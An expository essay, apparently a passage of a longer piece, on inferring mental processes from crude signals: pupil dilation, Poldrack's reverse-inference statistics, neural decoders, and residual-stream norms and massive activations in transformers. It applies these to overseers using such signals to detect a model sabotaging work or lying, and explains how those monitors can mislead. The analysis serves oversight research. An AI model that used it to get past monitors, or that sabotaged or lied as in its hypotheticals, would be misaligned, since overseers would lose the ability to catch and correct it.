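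Megemont and colleagues point out that the pupil is a much better guide to activity in the locus coeruleus when averaged over many trials. But averaging doesn't help anyone who needs to know what caused one particular dilation. Even knowing that the locus coeruleus was active would not be enough to identify effort, because its cells also respond to pain, unfamiliar stimuli and waking up.

### Zénon's information gain

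Alexandre Zénon proposed in 2019 that the many psychological causes of dilation are really one. In his account, the pupil responds to information gain, meaning how much the brain changes its beliefs when something happens. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between beliefs after an observation (the posterior) and beliefs before it (the prior). *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes* gives the formula, which with base-2 logarithms is

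D = Σ p(h|d) log₂ [p(h|d) / p(h)]

Here p(h) is the prior probability of a hypothesis h, p(h|d) is its probability after the observation d, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Suppose a doctor thinks an infection is equally likely to be bacterial or viral, and a test raises the probability that it is bacterial to 0.9. The gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If a second test then returns the probability to 0.5, the doctor becomes less certain, but the information gain is still positive, about 0.74 bits, because it measures how much beliefs change.

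Information gain differs from surprise, which is −log₂ p(d) and depends only on how improbable the observation was. If you know that a six-sided die is fair, any roll has a surprise of 2.58 bits, but you learn nothing about the die from it.

Gehmacher, Schubert and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between pupil dilation and neural surprise in natural language comprehension*, found a similar distinction in the pupils of 28 people listening to audiobooks. They used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how improbable each word was and how much its meaning differed from what the context suggested. Brain recordings reflected both measures, but the pupil reflected only the difference in meaning. This fits Zénon's idea reasonably well, since an unusual synonym is improbable but hardly changes what a listener believes about the story.

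Colizoli, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal more directly in *Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error*. They calculated the information gain on every trial using an ideal learner, a model that updates its beliefs perfectly from the events each person saw. In the first task, 24 people learned that a shape usually came before a pattern tilted one way, and predicted the tilt. In the second, 47 people judged whether a letter and a colour had often appeared together, then heard a tone that indicated whether they were right.

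About a second after the outcome, larger information gains were associated with smaller pupils in the first task and larger pupils in the second. Earlier results also conflict. O'Reilly and colleagues found smaller pupils with larger gains in an eye-movement task, while in a number-prediction study that Colizoli and colleagues cite, the direction depended on whether people performed well or badly.

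Colizoli and colleagues originally suggested that the direction depended on whether average uncertainty rose or fell during the task. They withdrew this suggestion during peer review, partly because new experiments in their laboratory contradicted it. One reviewer complained that the paper offers no unifying explanation for the reversal. The tasks differed in what people saw, heard and had to learn, so there are many possible explanations. The reviewer also noted that nobody had checked whether the ideal learner's predictions matched what participants did.

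Zénon's account has a further difficulty with the classic experiments on effort. The answer to 16 × 23 follows from the question, so an ideal reasoner gains no information by working it out. People clearly do learn the answer by working it out, but measuring what they gain requires a model of how a limited mind holds beliefs about its own unfinished calculations, which a model of an ideal learner can't provide.

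If the account is nonetheless right, and someone finds the rule that sets the direction, pupil size would measure something with an exact definition and a unit, which "effort" and "arousal" lack. Researchers could also show the account to be wrong, which is an advantage over theories that fit any result. But the signal wouldn't be more specific. The doctor gained 0.53 bits by moving from even odds between two hypotheses to nine to one. A juror who makes the same shift about whether a witness is lying gains the same amount, because the formula uses only the probabilities, not what the hypotheses are about. To calculate the gain, a researcher has to know which hypotheses the person is considering, and that is most of what an observer would want to learn from the signal.

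### One kind of arousal or several?

Pupil size might measure how aroused someone is, even if it can't identify what they are thinking. In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists thought of arousal as a single scale from deep sleep to panic. On this view, heart rate, sweating and brain waves all measure the same thing.

John Lacey argued in 1967 that arousal of the brain, of the body and of behaviour are different things that often occur together. He and his colleagues had found that when people paid attention to lights or sounds, their skin conductance rose, as it does when people sweat more, but their heart rate fell. When people did mental arithmetic, both rose. Under the drug atropine, an animal can also be awake and active while its brain produces the slow waves typical of sleep.

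Later research has largely supported him. Strauch and colleagues report that how pleasant a stimulus is affects heart rate but not skin conductance or pupil size. Mental fatigue affects heart rate variability but leaves the pupil, skin conductance and brain waves largely unchanged. Heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size all respond when people prepare for a task, but a strong response on one does not reliably come with a strong response on the others, either across people or across trials. This is partly because skin conductance depends mainly on sympathetic nerves and heart rate mainly on parasympathetic ones, while the pupil depends on both.

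The idea of a general state has survived in a weaker form. *Evidence for domain-general arousal from semantic and neuroimaging meta-analyses reconciles opposing views* combined brain-imaging results on hard thinking, emotion, waking up and sex. All four involved a shared network in the cortex, but each also had its own pattern. A measure of the shared part would therefore leave out the differences between them.

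In 1990, John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary classified the ways psychological states can relate to physiological signals. Two of the relations matter here. In a one-to-one relation, a state always produces a certain signal and nothing else does, so an observer can infer the state from the signal. In a many-to-one relation, several states produce the same signal, so the observer can't tell which of them is present. Pupil dilation, skin conductance and heart rate are each many-to-one when measured on their own.

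A many-to-one signal can still be useful, and Cacioppo and Tassinary described two ways to improve it. One is to combine signals, because a pattern across several signals may be specific to one state even if no single signal is. For example, pleasantness affects the heart but not the pupil, so recording both might separate states that have the same effect on the pupil.

The other is to restrict the setting so that only a few states are possible. Strauch and colleagues describe a method that could let people who can't move or speak answer yes-or-no questions. They do mental arithmetic while the answer they want is presented, which widens their pupils. In *Pupil size tracks perceptual content and surprise*, people watched a target that seemed to vanish and return although it never moved. Their pupils widened more when it seemed to vanish than when it seemed to return, and the size of the dilation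 predicted which change they reported. As in the experiments on effort, both examples depend on the experimenter having already narrowed down what a dilation could mean, here to two possibilities.

### Reconstructing brain activity from the pupil

The strongest evidence that one number can reveal a great deal about a brain comes from *Arousal as a universal embedding for spatiotemporal brain dynamics* (Raut et al., *Nature*, 2025). The researchers filmed the pupils of awake mice while imaging the surface of the cortex to record metabolism, blood oxygen, and calcium in neurons, which rises when they fire. They then reconstructed much of the activity in these images from pupil diameter alone.

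The work builds on a theory that waves of activity linked to arousal travel across the whole brain (Raut, Snyder and colleagues, 2021, *Global waves synchronize the brain's functional systems with fluctuating arousal*). The theory attributes to these waves much of the brain's spontaneous activity, which continues when an animal has no task. Neuroscientists usually interpret this activity as communication between particular regions. If the theory is right, a measure of arousal should predict activity in many parts of the brain at once.

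A single pupil reading isn't enough to estimate average voltage across the cortex accurately. In mice, *Cortical Networks Relating to Arousal Are Differentially Coupled to Neural Activity* found a correlation of about 0.5 between the two. A straight-line prediction from pupil diameter would therefore account for only about a quarter (0.5²) of the variation in average voltage.

Raut and colleagues used the pupil's recent history, through a technique called delay embedding. A photograph of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing does not show which way it is moving, but a second photograph from a moment earlier does. Likewise, a pupil of 1 mm that is widening may go with a different brain state from a pupil of 1 mm that is narrowing. *Investigation of Nonlinear Pupil Dynamics by Recurrence Quantification Analysis* gives the general form:

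Y(t) = [y(t), y(t − τ), y(t − 2τ), …, y(t − (m − 1)τ)]

Here y(t) is the pupil's size at time t, τ is a fixed delay and m is the number of readings. With a delay of half a second and four readings, each moment gets a list of four sizes covering the last second and a half. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, for a suitable system without noise, a long enough list of such readings from one measurement is generally enough to reconstruct the state of the whole system. Raut and colleagues trained a neural network to compress the pupil's history into a few numbers and predict the brain images from them. Its predictions were better than those from a single pupil reading with the best delay.

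*Physiological arousal as a predominant source of individual differences* cites evidence from rodents that arousal alone can explain a large fraction of spontaneous brain activity. This strongly suggests that a scalar signal can be informative. The paper looks for the same effect in people by measuring how much arousal affects the networks seen in brain scans.

The method recovers a global state and how it changes over seconds. It can estimate where a mouse is in a cycle of rising and falling arousal, and what the whole cortex typically looks like at that point. It does not recover particular thoughts, nor did Raut and colleagues intend it to. Their images blur together large numbers of neurons, including neighbours that may respond to quite different things. The network also has to predict the same image whenever the pupil's history is the same. If a mouse remembers food on one occasion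 and a predator on another, and its pupil does the same thing both times, the method cannot predict any difference in its brain activity.

Takens's theorem shows that a long enough recording of one measurement can reconstruct a whole system, but it requires exact measurements and a system that runs by fixed rules. Brains constantly receive new input and pupil recordings are noisy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a long pupil recording contains a person's thoughts. The pupil is also slow, following changes only up to about three cycles per second. According to Strauch and colleagues, people who deliberately signal with their pupils by looking back and forth between near and far manage about six bits per minute, enough to pick one option out of 64. Methods that give each letter on a screen its own flicker are faster, but they rely on a preset match between flickers and letters.

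Even much richer measurements seem to reveal arousal more readily than what the arousal is about. In *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching*, researchers used brain scans to predict how emotionally aroused people were from moment to moment during a film. Their model also worked for other people watching other films. They found no comparable model for predicting whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

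## When does a signal justify an inference to a specific process?

Brain scanners record activity at tens of thousands of points rather than producing a single number, but many researchers who use them still reasoned like someone who sees a pupil widen and concludes that its owner is thinking hard. When they found unexpected activity in a region, they looked up which mental process earlier studies had linked to that region and concluded that the same process was at work. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack called this an epidemic in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) and admitted that his own papers had contributed to it.

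One of his examples is a study of mother rats. Their striatum, a region that earlier studies had linked to reward, was more active when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

The reasoning has this form:

1. If process P occurs, signal S occurs.
2. S occurred.
3. So P occurred.

Inferring process P from signal S because P produces S is invalid. Logicians call this error affirming the consequent. Rain wets grass, but wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have left a sprinkler on. The inference would be valid only if S never occurred without P.

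Poldrack saw some value in such inferences. Wet grass is some evidence of rain, and scientists constantly reason from effects to likely causes, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence a given signal provides.

### Broca's area and language

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

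p(P|S) / p(not P|S) = [p(S|P) / p(S|not P)] × [p(P) / p(not P)]

The last term is the odds of P before anyone observes the signal, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which Poldrack calls the Bayes factor. It is how many times more often the signal occurs with P than without it. A signal that always occurs with P is still no evidence for P if it always occurs without P too, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. A signal's value as evidence therefore depends on its selectivity, the extent to which it occurs with one process and not with others.

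Poldrack estimated the selectivity of Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in the region and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
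| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 per cent) and 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5 per cent), a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If a researcher initially thinks a task is as likely to involve language as not, activity in Broca's area raises the probability of language from 0.5 to 0.69. By a convention that Poldrack cites, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong, so one of the best-known links between a brain region and a mental function supports only a weak inference.

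Even odds are also a high prior. Poldrack notes that researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes their task did not directly manipulate, so the prior probability is usually low. With a prior of 0.1, the same activity raises the probability that language processing is involved only to 0.20.

The counts also show that inactivity in the region is very weak evidence against language processing. The region was inactive in 81 per cent of the language comparisons and 92 per cent of the others, a ratio of 0.88, which lowers a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47. An overseer would learn a little from an alarm with these rates going off, but almost nothing from its silence.

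These figures depend on what researchers choose to study and how the database labels it. BrainMap's "language" label covers spelling, sound, meaning, speech and grammar, so the counts can't support an inference to any one of them. Poldrack thought powerful reverse inference would require a much more detailed classification of mental processes.

He also repeated the search with cubes of different sizes around the same point. The likelihood ratio was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide, 2.4 for 12 mm, 2.3 for 20 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. Starting from even odds, the smallest cube gives a probability of 0.82 and the largest gives 0.63. A common anatomical definition of Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, which puts it among the larger, less selective sizes.

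Selectivity presumably falls because a larger region includes more tissue that does other things. A norm averaged over all of a network's layers pools activity about as broadly as possible. Brains and transformers may divide their work differently, so Poldrack's numbers don't carry over, but a measure that covers more of a system will generally respond to more of what the system does.

### Known tasks and stated rivals

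The denominator of the likelihood ratio is an average over everything that might be happening when P is absent:

p(S|not P) = Σ p(S|Rᵢ) p(Rᵢ|not P)

Here each Rᵢ is one of the other possible states of the system. Suppose a signal appears in 80 per cent of cases when process P is at work. When P is absent, a rival process is at work half the time and also produces the signal in 80 per cent of those cases. The other half of the time, the signal appears in 10 per cent of cases. The signal therefore appears in 45 per cent of all cases without P, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.8. If the observer knows that the task rules out the rival, the 45 per cent drops to 10 and the same signal has a likelihood ratio of 8.

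This idea underlies Hutzler's (2014) well-known reply to Poldrack, *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, which proposed calculating selectivity within a given task rather than across the whole literature. A region that takes part in many processes may take part in only one of those that the task could involve.

Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis and pointed out that he had never dismissed reverse inference altogether. But he thought the analysis supported his point that the method works only in a limited domain, which excludes most of its actual uses. Researchers almost always use reverse inference where they don't know what to expect, and they rarely have data from very similar tasks.

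Overseers usually know what task a model has been set, which rules out many possible causes of a signal. But they worry most about processes that depart from the task, and records of the task going normally don't show how often those processes occur or what signal they produce.

The philosopher Edouard Machery objected instead to the use of prior probabilities. *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, a review of the debate by Calzavarini and Cevolani, describes his proposal to state reverse inferences purely in terms of likelihoods. A researcher names two hypotheses and asks which makes the signal more probable. Suppose a signal appears in 60 per cent of cases when people add numbers, 10 per cent when they recall a name and 60 per cent when they translate a sentence. The signal favours addition over recall by six to one but does not distinguish addition from translation.

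This comparison requires the researcher to name the alternatives, but not to decide how common addition is. It shows only which of two explanations fits better, so addition can be favoured over recall by six to one even when the person was translating. An overseer deciding whether to stop a model also needs to know how probable misbehaviour is.

*Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) shows how researchers can compare theories without knowing how selective any brain region is. People who recognise a word from an earlier list sometimes remember the moment they saw it and sometimes just know that it was there. In one theory, these judgements reflect stronger and weaker versions of the same memory. In another, they draw on two different processes, recollection and familiarity. Henson and colleagues found that a region near the back of the brain was more active for "remember"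 judgements and one in the right frontal lobe was more active for "know" judgements. Both regions were also more active for these judgements than for new words. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a single process that varies only in strength.

In a further experiment, people also rated their confidence. The right frontal region was most active when they were unsure, whether they judged the word old or new. The evidence for a second process still held, but that process now looked more like checking an uncertain answer than a separate kind of memory.

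Henson's argument needs at least two measurements. If only the first region had been measured, its greater activity for "remember" would have been consistent with a single memory process that was stronger in that condition. Similarly, when any scalar signal on its own is higher in one condition than in another, an observer can always explain the difference as more of the same process.

### Pain, conflict or effort?

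Poldrack's search covered one region and one broad category. Tal Yarkoni and colleagues automated the approach with Neurosynth, introduced in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011). The software finds words that appear often in a paper, such as "pain", and extracts the brain coordinates the paper reports. It treats each word as a stand-in for a mental process and estimates the probability of that process given activity at each point in the brain. By the time of Calzavarini and Cevolani's review, Neurosynth covered more than 14,000 studies.

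In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is selective for pain. Many researchers had linked the region to conflict between competing responses, executive control or noticing important events. Lieberman and Eisenberger agreed that all of these activate it, but concluded that only pain could be reliably inferred from its activity.

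Yarkoni disagreed with this use of his software. The comparison relied on Z-scores, which reflect how sure one can be that an association exists, so even a weak association can score highly in a large database. He also pointed out that 3.5 per cent of the studies mention pain and 16 per cent mention memory. If these shares were the priors and activity had a likelihood ratio of 4 for each term, the probability would be about 13 per cent for pain and 43 per cent for memory. Neurosynth removes this difference by giving every term a prior of 0.5, which is no more realistic. The shares also reflect how often neuroscientists write about pain, rather than how often people are in pain.

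*Functional differentiation in the human ventromedial frontal lobe* seems to have run into the same problem with another frontal region. Cognition and reward had posterior probabilities of about 0.15 to 0.2, while most other categories had 0.015 to 0.05, even though the chance of activation was fairly similar across categories. The paper suggests that the database may simply contain more studies of cognition and reward.

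Yarkoni thought researchers could conclude "almost nothing" about pain from cingulate activity in a particular study. Calzavarini and Cevolani consider this too pessimistic, because neuroscientists haven't agreed on how to compare reverse inferences. Some use the posterior probability and others the likelihood ratio, which can lead to different conclusions. If a process has a prior of 0.9 and the ratio is 1, the process is very probable, but the signal has added no evidence for it. With a prior of 0.01 and a ratio of 20, the signal is strong evidence for the process, yet the posterior is only 17 per cent. An overseer needs the ratio to judge how strongly the signal supports the process, and the posterior to decide how to respond.

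*When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts that many papers took activity in the anterior cingulate as a sign of cognitive conflict, until later work showed that physical or mental effort also activates the region when there is no conflict. Some of the activity that researchers attributed to conflict may just have come from people working harder.

Large databases are probably more useful for suggesting what to test next, as Poldrack recommended in 2011. For example, Pauli and colleagues used Neurosynth to calculate likelihood ratios for different parts of the striatum. They found the expected links with reward, but they also found that one part was associated with working memory and arithmetic, which researchers had usually assigned to the cortex. This result is a reason to run further experiments on the striatum and to be cautious about the findings on mother rats.

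### What a successful decoder shows

Scalars and regional averages may fail because they leave out the pattern of activity. Many neuroscientists now train a classifier on the whole pattern, much as AI laboratories train probes on hidden states. These neuroscientists often assume that if a classifier can read some information from a pattern of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this assumption the decoder's dictum in *Decoding the Brain*.

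Ritchie and colleagues think the dictum is false, because a classifier will use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, where neuroscientists understand unusually well how cells respond to the angle of a line. Classifiers can read the angle from brain scans, even though each point in a scan covers too large an area to resolve the columns of cells that encode it. The classifiers may be using uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how the region maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the image.

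Decoding accuracy can even mislead researchers about which region specialises in a process. In one experiment, classifiers identified the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from primary visual cortex but only 65 per cent from V5, the area that specialises in motion. A failure to decode information also does not show that a region lacks it. Single-cell recordings show that some areas of the macaque brain strongly represent face identity, but classifiers could not decode it from scans of those areas.

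How much this matters to an overseer depends on which of two kinds of reverse inference the overseer is making. Weiskopf distinguishes them in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*. In a functional reverse inference, activity indicates a process because it carries out that process. A predictive reverse inference requires only that the activity be a reliable sign of the process, as a blood marker can be a sign of a disease without causing it. Weiskopf's example is a neural signature of deception, which might be good evidence in court even if it had nothing to do with how the brain forms an intention to deceive.

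Prediction is often enough for overseers. If a number reliably rose when a model was about to sabotage its work, they could use it without knowing why it rose. The objection to the decoder's dictum would then matter much less, since it concerns what a system represents rather than what an observer can predict.

A signal that an observer doesn't understand may stop working without warning. Weiskopf points out in *What Decoding Can't Do* that classifiers aren't designed to track causes. In one study, researchers could decode from 30 per cent of all the points in the brain whether people were receiving reinforcement, but most of those points are unlikely to be where that processing happens. If people press different buttons in two tasks, a classifier can use activity in the motor cortex to tell the tasks apart, but it will presumably fail when the buttons change. *Decoding brain activity using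 a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) found little evidence that classifiers trained on narrow sets of tasks generalise to new laboratories, designs and groups of people.

Inspecting a classifier's weights doesn't necessarily show where the difference between conditions comes from, even when the classifier correctly identifies which condition a person is in. Weiskopf describes a study by Rasmussen and colleagues in which the most accurate settings, at about 72 per cent, produced maps of important brain regions that were uncorrelated from one run to the next. Settings that made the maps more consistent, with a correlation of 0.5, reduced accuracy to chance.

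### What a summary loses

A scalar signal can be no better than the states from which an observer computes it. Let P be the process, h the hidden state, and s a number computed from h. The mutual information I(P; h) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about P. One can add up what h and s jointly reveal about P by starting with either of them:

I(P; h) + I(P; s|h) = I(P; s) + I(P; h|s)

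The term I(P; s|h) is what s adds for someone who already has h. It is zero, because anyone who has h can calculate s. So

I(P; s) = I(P; h) − I(P; h|s)

Mutual information is never negative, so s cannot carry more information about P than h does. This is the data-processing inequality. The information s loses is exactly what h would add for someone who knows only s. The inequality applies to the norm and to output entropy, because the model calculates its logits from the final hidden state. If a signal combines several layers or tokens, it cannot carry more information about P than all of those hidden states do together.

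Here is a toy network with a hidden state of two entries. It is doing one of four things, all equally likely.

| Process | Hidden state | Norm | First entry minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sum | (3, 4) | 5 | −1 |
| Easy lie | (4, 3) | 5 | 1 |
| Hard sum | (6, 8) | 10 | −2 |
| Hard lie | (8, 6) | 10 | 2 |

The hidden state provides the 2 bits needed to identify the process completely, while its norm provides only 1. In this network, the norm separates hard from easy without error, but an overseer who used it to look for lies would do no better than chance, because an easy sum and an easy lie have different hidden states with the same norm. In a real model whose hidden state has 4,096 entries, fixing the norm still leaves 4,095 dimensions in which the state can vary.

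Output entropy has the same weakness. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, "no" 0.2 and "unsure" 0.1 has an entropy of about 1.16 bits. If we swap the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the model will probably give the opposite answer, but the entropy will be the same.

Averages can mislead brain-imaging researchers in the same way. Ritchie and colleagues cite an experiment by Kok and colleagues in which people saw striped patterns at expected or unexpected angles. Expected patterns produced less overall activity in primary visual cortex, yet a classifier could identify their angle more accurately. Someone who had only the average might have concluded that the region was doing less with the expected patterns.

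The last column of the table is also a single number, however, and its sign detects every lie. So a single number can be informative about a process. For any yes-or-no question about P, the likelihood ratio p(h|P) / p(h|not P) keeps all the information the full hidden state h contains about the answer. A well-trained probe approximates this ratio, but it needs labelled examples, which an effort signal doesn't.

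The inequality also compares the scalar with the best possible use of the hidden state, which no real probe achieves. A probe with thousands of weights and a few dozen training examples may learn patterns that occur in those examples only by chance, and the scalar could well outperform it.

### Power traces

An observer can learn a great deal from one number if they record it over time and know what could have produced it. In 1999, the cryptographers Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed that recordings of a chip's power consumption, known as power traces, can reveal the secret key the chip uses to encrypt data. Each point in a power trace is a single number for the whole chip, as crude a summary as any effort signal.

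A series of readings can carry more information than a single reading, because the data-processing inequality limits the series only by the information in the whole series of internal states. A reading with eight distinguishable levels can carry at most 3 bits, but a thousand such readings can carry up to 3,000. An observer may still be unable to interpret them. Interpretation is easier with cryptographic chips because they usually run published algorithms, so the observer already knows which steps the chip carries out and in what order, and only has to work out the key.

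A household electricity meter is a more familiar case. Someone who knows which appliances a house contains and when its occupants get up can probably tell when a jump in power use comes from the kettle. In an unfamiliar house, the same jump might come from a heater or a hairdryer.

A language model that writes a thousand tokens produces a thousand readings of its norm, but nobody has a list of the processes it might go through or knows when each would occur. An operator could learn some of this by running the model many times on prompts designed to produce a known process at a known point, and recording the typical trace. The result would be established only for those prompts, and the operator would still have to find out whether other processes leave the same trace.

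### How to strengthen an inference

One way to strengthen a reverse inference is to measure how often the signal appears without the process. Most experiments aren't designed for this. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* explains that a standard brain-imaging study compares a task with a control condition, which shows that the task activates a region but not that the region is specific to one process. To measure how selective a region is, researchers need a wide range of cases in which the process is absent.

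Overseers also need many runs without the process. Suppose a signal appears in 80 per cent of runs with the process and in none of 20 runs without it. The estimated likelihood ratio is infinite. But if the true rate without the process were 10 per cent, there would be a 12 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms in 20 runs, so the true ratio could easily be as low as 8.

The test cases without the process should resemble the cases in which the overseer will use the signal. In the earlier example, the likelihood ratio was 8 when the rival process was absent and 1.8 when it was active half the time. A laboratory that tested the signal only on simple prompts might report a ratio of 8 to customers for whom it will be 1.8. Restricting the signal to a well-understood task also helps, because there are fewer rival processes to overlook.

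A second signal can help even more, because the likelihood ratios of independent signals multiply. Two signals as weak as activity in Broca's area have a combined ratio of about 5, and three have a ratio of about 11.5, enough to count as strong evidence. Poldrack's example is the work of Joshua Greene and colleagues on moral dilemmas. When people considered personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others, activity changed in regions the researchers linked to emotion. People also took longer to approve of such actions than to reject them, and the pattern was reversed for impersonal dilemmas. Greene and colleagues interpreted the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. Poldrack thought this interpretation, if plausible, strengthened the inference from the scans.

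*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) is more sceptical, drawing on the philosopher Colin Klein's argument that the brain regions involved take part in many processes, which makes the scans a very weak test of Greene's theory. Response times are open to the same objection, because people may be slow to answer for many reasons besides emotional conflict. Poldrack noted that reverse inference from behaviour has the same limits as reverse inference from the brain.

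How much a second signal adds also depends on whether the two signals share causes other than the process. Suppose each signal appears in 80 per cent of runs with the process, independently of the other. Without the process, the first appears only when an answer is long and the second only when the topic is unusual, each in 20 per cent of runs. Either signal alone has a likelihood ratio of 4. If length and topic are unrelated, both signals appear together in 64 per cent of runs with the process and 4 per cent of runs without it, a ratio of 16. But if long answers trigger both signals, they appear together in 20 per cent of runs without the process, and the ratio falls to 3.2, slightly lower than for one signal alone.

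## What makes a network's activations large or its output entropy high?

A norm can be large for reasons other than hard reasoning, and many of them follow from how a transformer does its arithmetic. The layer, the token's position in the text and the training settings can each change a norm severalfold, and sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. An overseer has to know about these causes to judge how often a large norm occurs without hard reasoning.

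### Why norms grow with depth

The hidden state is a running total of the layers' updates, and such totals tend to get longer. If a layer adds an update u to a hidden state h, the new squared norm is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² + 2‖h‖‖u‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between h and u. Only the last term can be negative, so the norm shrinks only if the update points against the existing state. Suppose h has length 10 and u has length 2. The new length is 12 if they point the same way, 10.2 if they are at right angles, and 8 if they point in opposite directions. The length stays at 10 only if the cosine is −0.1, an angle of about 96 degrees. An update therefore has to point slightly backwards just to stop the norm from growing.

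Over many layers, the size of the activations depends heavily on how closely the updates align. The sum of 64 updates, each of length 1, has length 8 if they are all at right angles to each other and 64 if they all point the same way.

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that we should expect activations to grow across layers. In a space with thousands of dimensions, successive updates are unlikely to keep pointing against the existing state by chance. They are more likely to point partly along it, because each layer computes its update from that state.

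Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this alignment in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The norm grew rapidly with depth. In much of the first half of the network, updates pointed against the existing state, which Csordás et al. interpret as erasing information, while updates in the second half mostly reinforced it. The norm can rise in both cases, so its growth doesn't show whether updates are opposing or reinforcing the existing state.

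Estimates of the growth vary widely. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the norm grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer in GPT2-XL between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. They also found that the norm fell over part of the network in some other models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analyses. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) say the norm commonly grows by several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers. Some of the disagreement is probably because the measurements start and stop at different points in the network.

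At least part of the growth in activations across layers is built into the trained weights, which don't change with the prompt. Heimersheim and Turner fed GPT2-XL's feed-forward networks random vectors of a fixed size, which contained no problem to solve. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs still grew from layer to layer at about the same rate as they did on real text.

Designers can also change the growth while barely changing how much a model computes. Srivastava and Kanan's design adjusts how strongly each layer reads from the hidden state and writes to it. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this made the variance of the hidden state 4 to 100 times that of the standard design, and its norm about 2 to 10 times as large. The amount of arithmetic changed by less than 0.02 per cent, and the model predicted text better. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, combines the outputs of earlier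 layers using learned weights instead of simply adding them up, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). Srivastava and Kanan note that this method keeps magnitudes bounded.

Comparing norms between models, or between layers of one model, therefore makes little sense. Even at a single layer, the formula gives no reason to expect larger norms on harder problems. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that in almost all the Pythia models it tested, updates were markedly less aligned with the hidden state when a question required chaining more relations. If the updates were the same length, the harder questions would produce smaller norms.

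### Massive activations

Some of the largest differences between tokens at the same layer come from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few fixed entries of the hidden state. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a common definition that requires a value to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the layer's median. It adds that smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

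In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early blocks add these extreme values, the middle blocks leave them almost unchanged, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly equal values of the opposite sign. They count each layer as two blocks, one for attention and one for the feed-forward network. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 56 blocks, the 8th and 10th add the values and the 54th and 55th cancel them. The values will therefore count toward the norm if an overseer reads it in the middle of the network, but mostly not at the end.

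The extreme values usually come from a feed-forward network that squares part of its input. For the affected entries, its output is approximately

output ≈ λ (s · x)²

where x is the token's normalised hidden state, s is a particular direction and λ is an unusually large number. Most tokens have almost no component along s, so they produce almost no output. But a token with ten times as large a component produces a hundred times as much.

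The first token in a text nearly always has a large component along s. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same transformation to it in every prompt, which turns it towards s. Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabularies of seven models in first position, and 98.4 to 99.9 per cent of them produced massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks can also produce massive activations, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

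Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's activations grow several hundredfold at one layer. In Qwen3-4B, the norm and direction of that token's activations then stayed nearly the same through the middle layers, whatever task the text came from. Overseers may therefore learn almost nothing about what the model is working on from the token with the largest norm.

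A single massive activation can outweigh thousands of ordinary entries because the norm squares each one. Take a hidden state with 4,096 entries, of which 4,095 have size 1 and one has size 1,000. The ordinary entries alone would have a norm of 64. With the large one, the norm is

√(4,095 × 1² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,002

and the large entry supplies 99.6 per cent of the squared norm. If all the ordinary entries doubled, the norm would rise only to 1,008, an increase of 0.6 per cent. If the large entry grew by 1 per cent and nothing else changed, the norm would rise to 1,012. So a tiny change in one entry can affect the norm more than a doubling of everything else.

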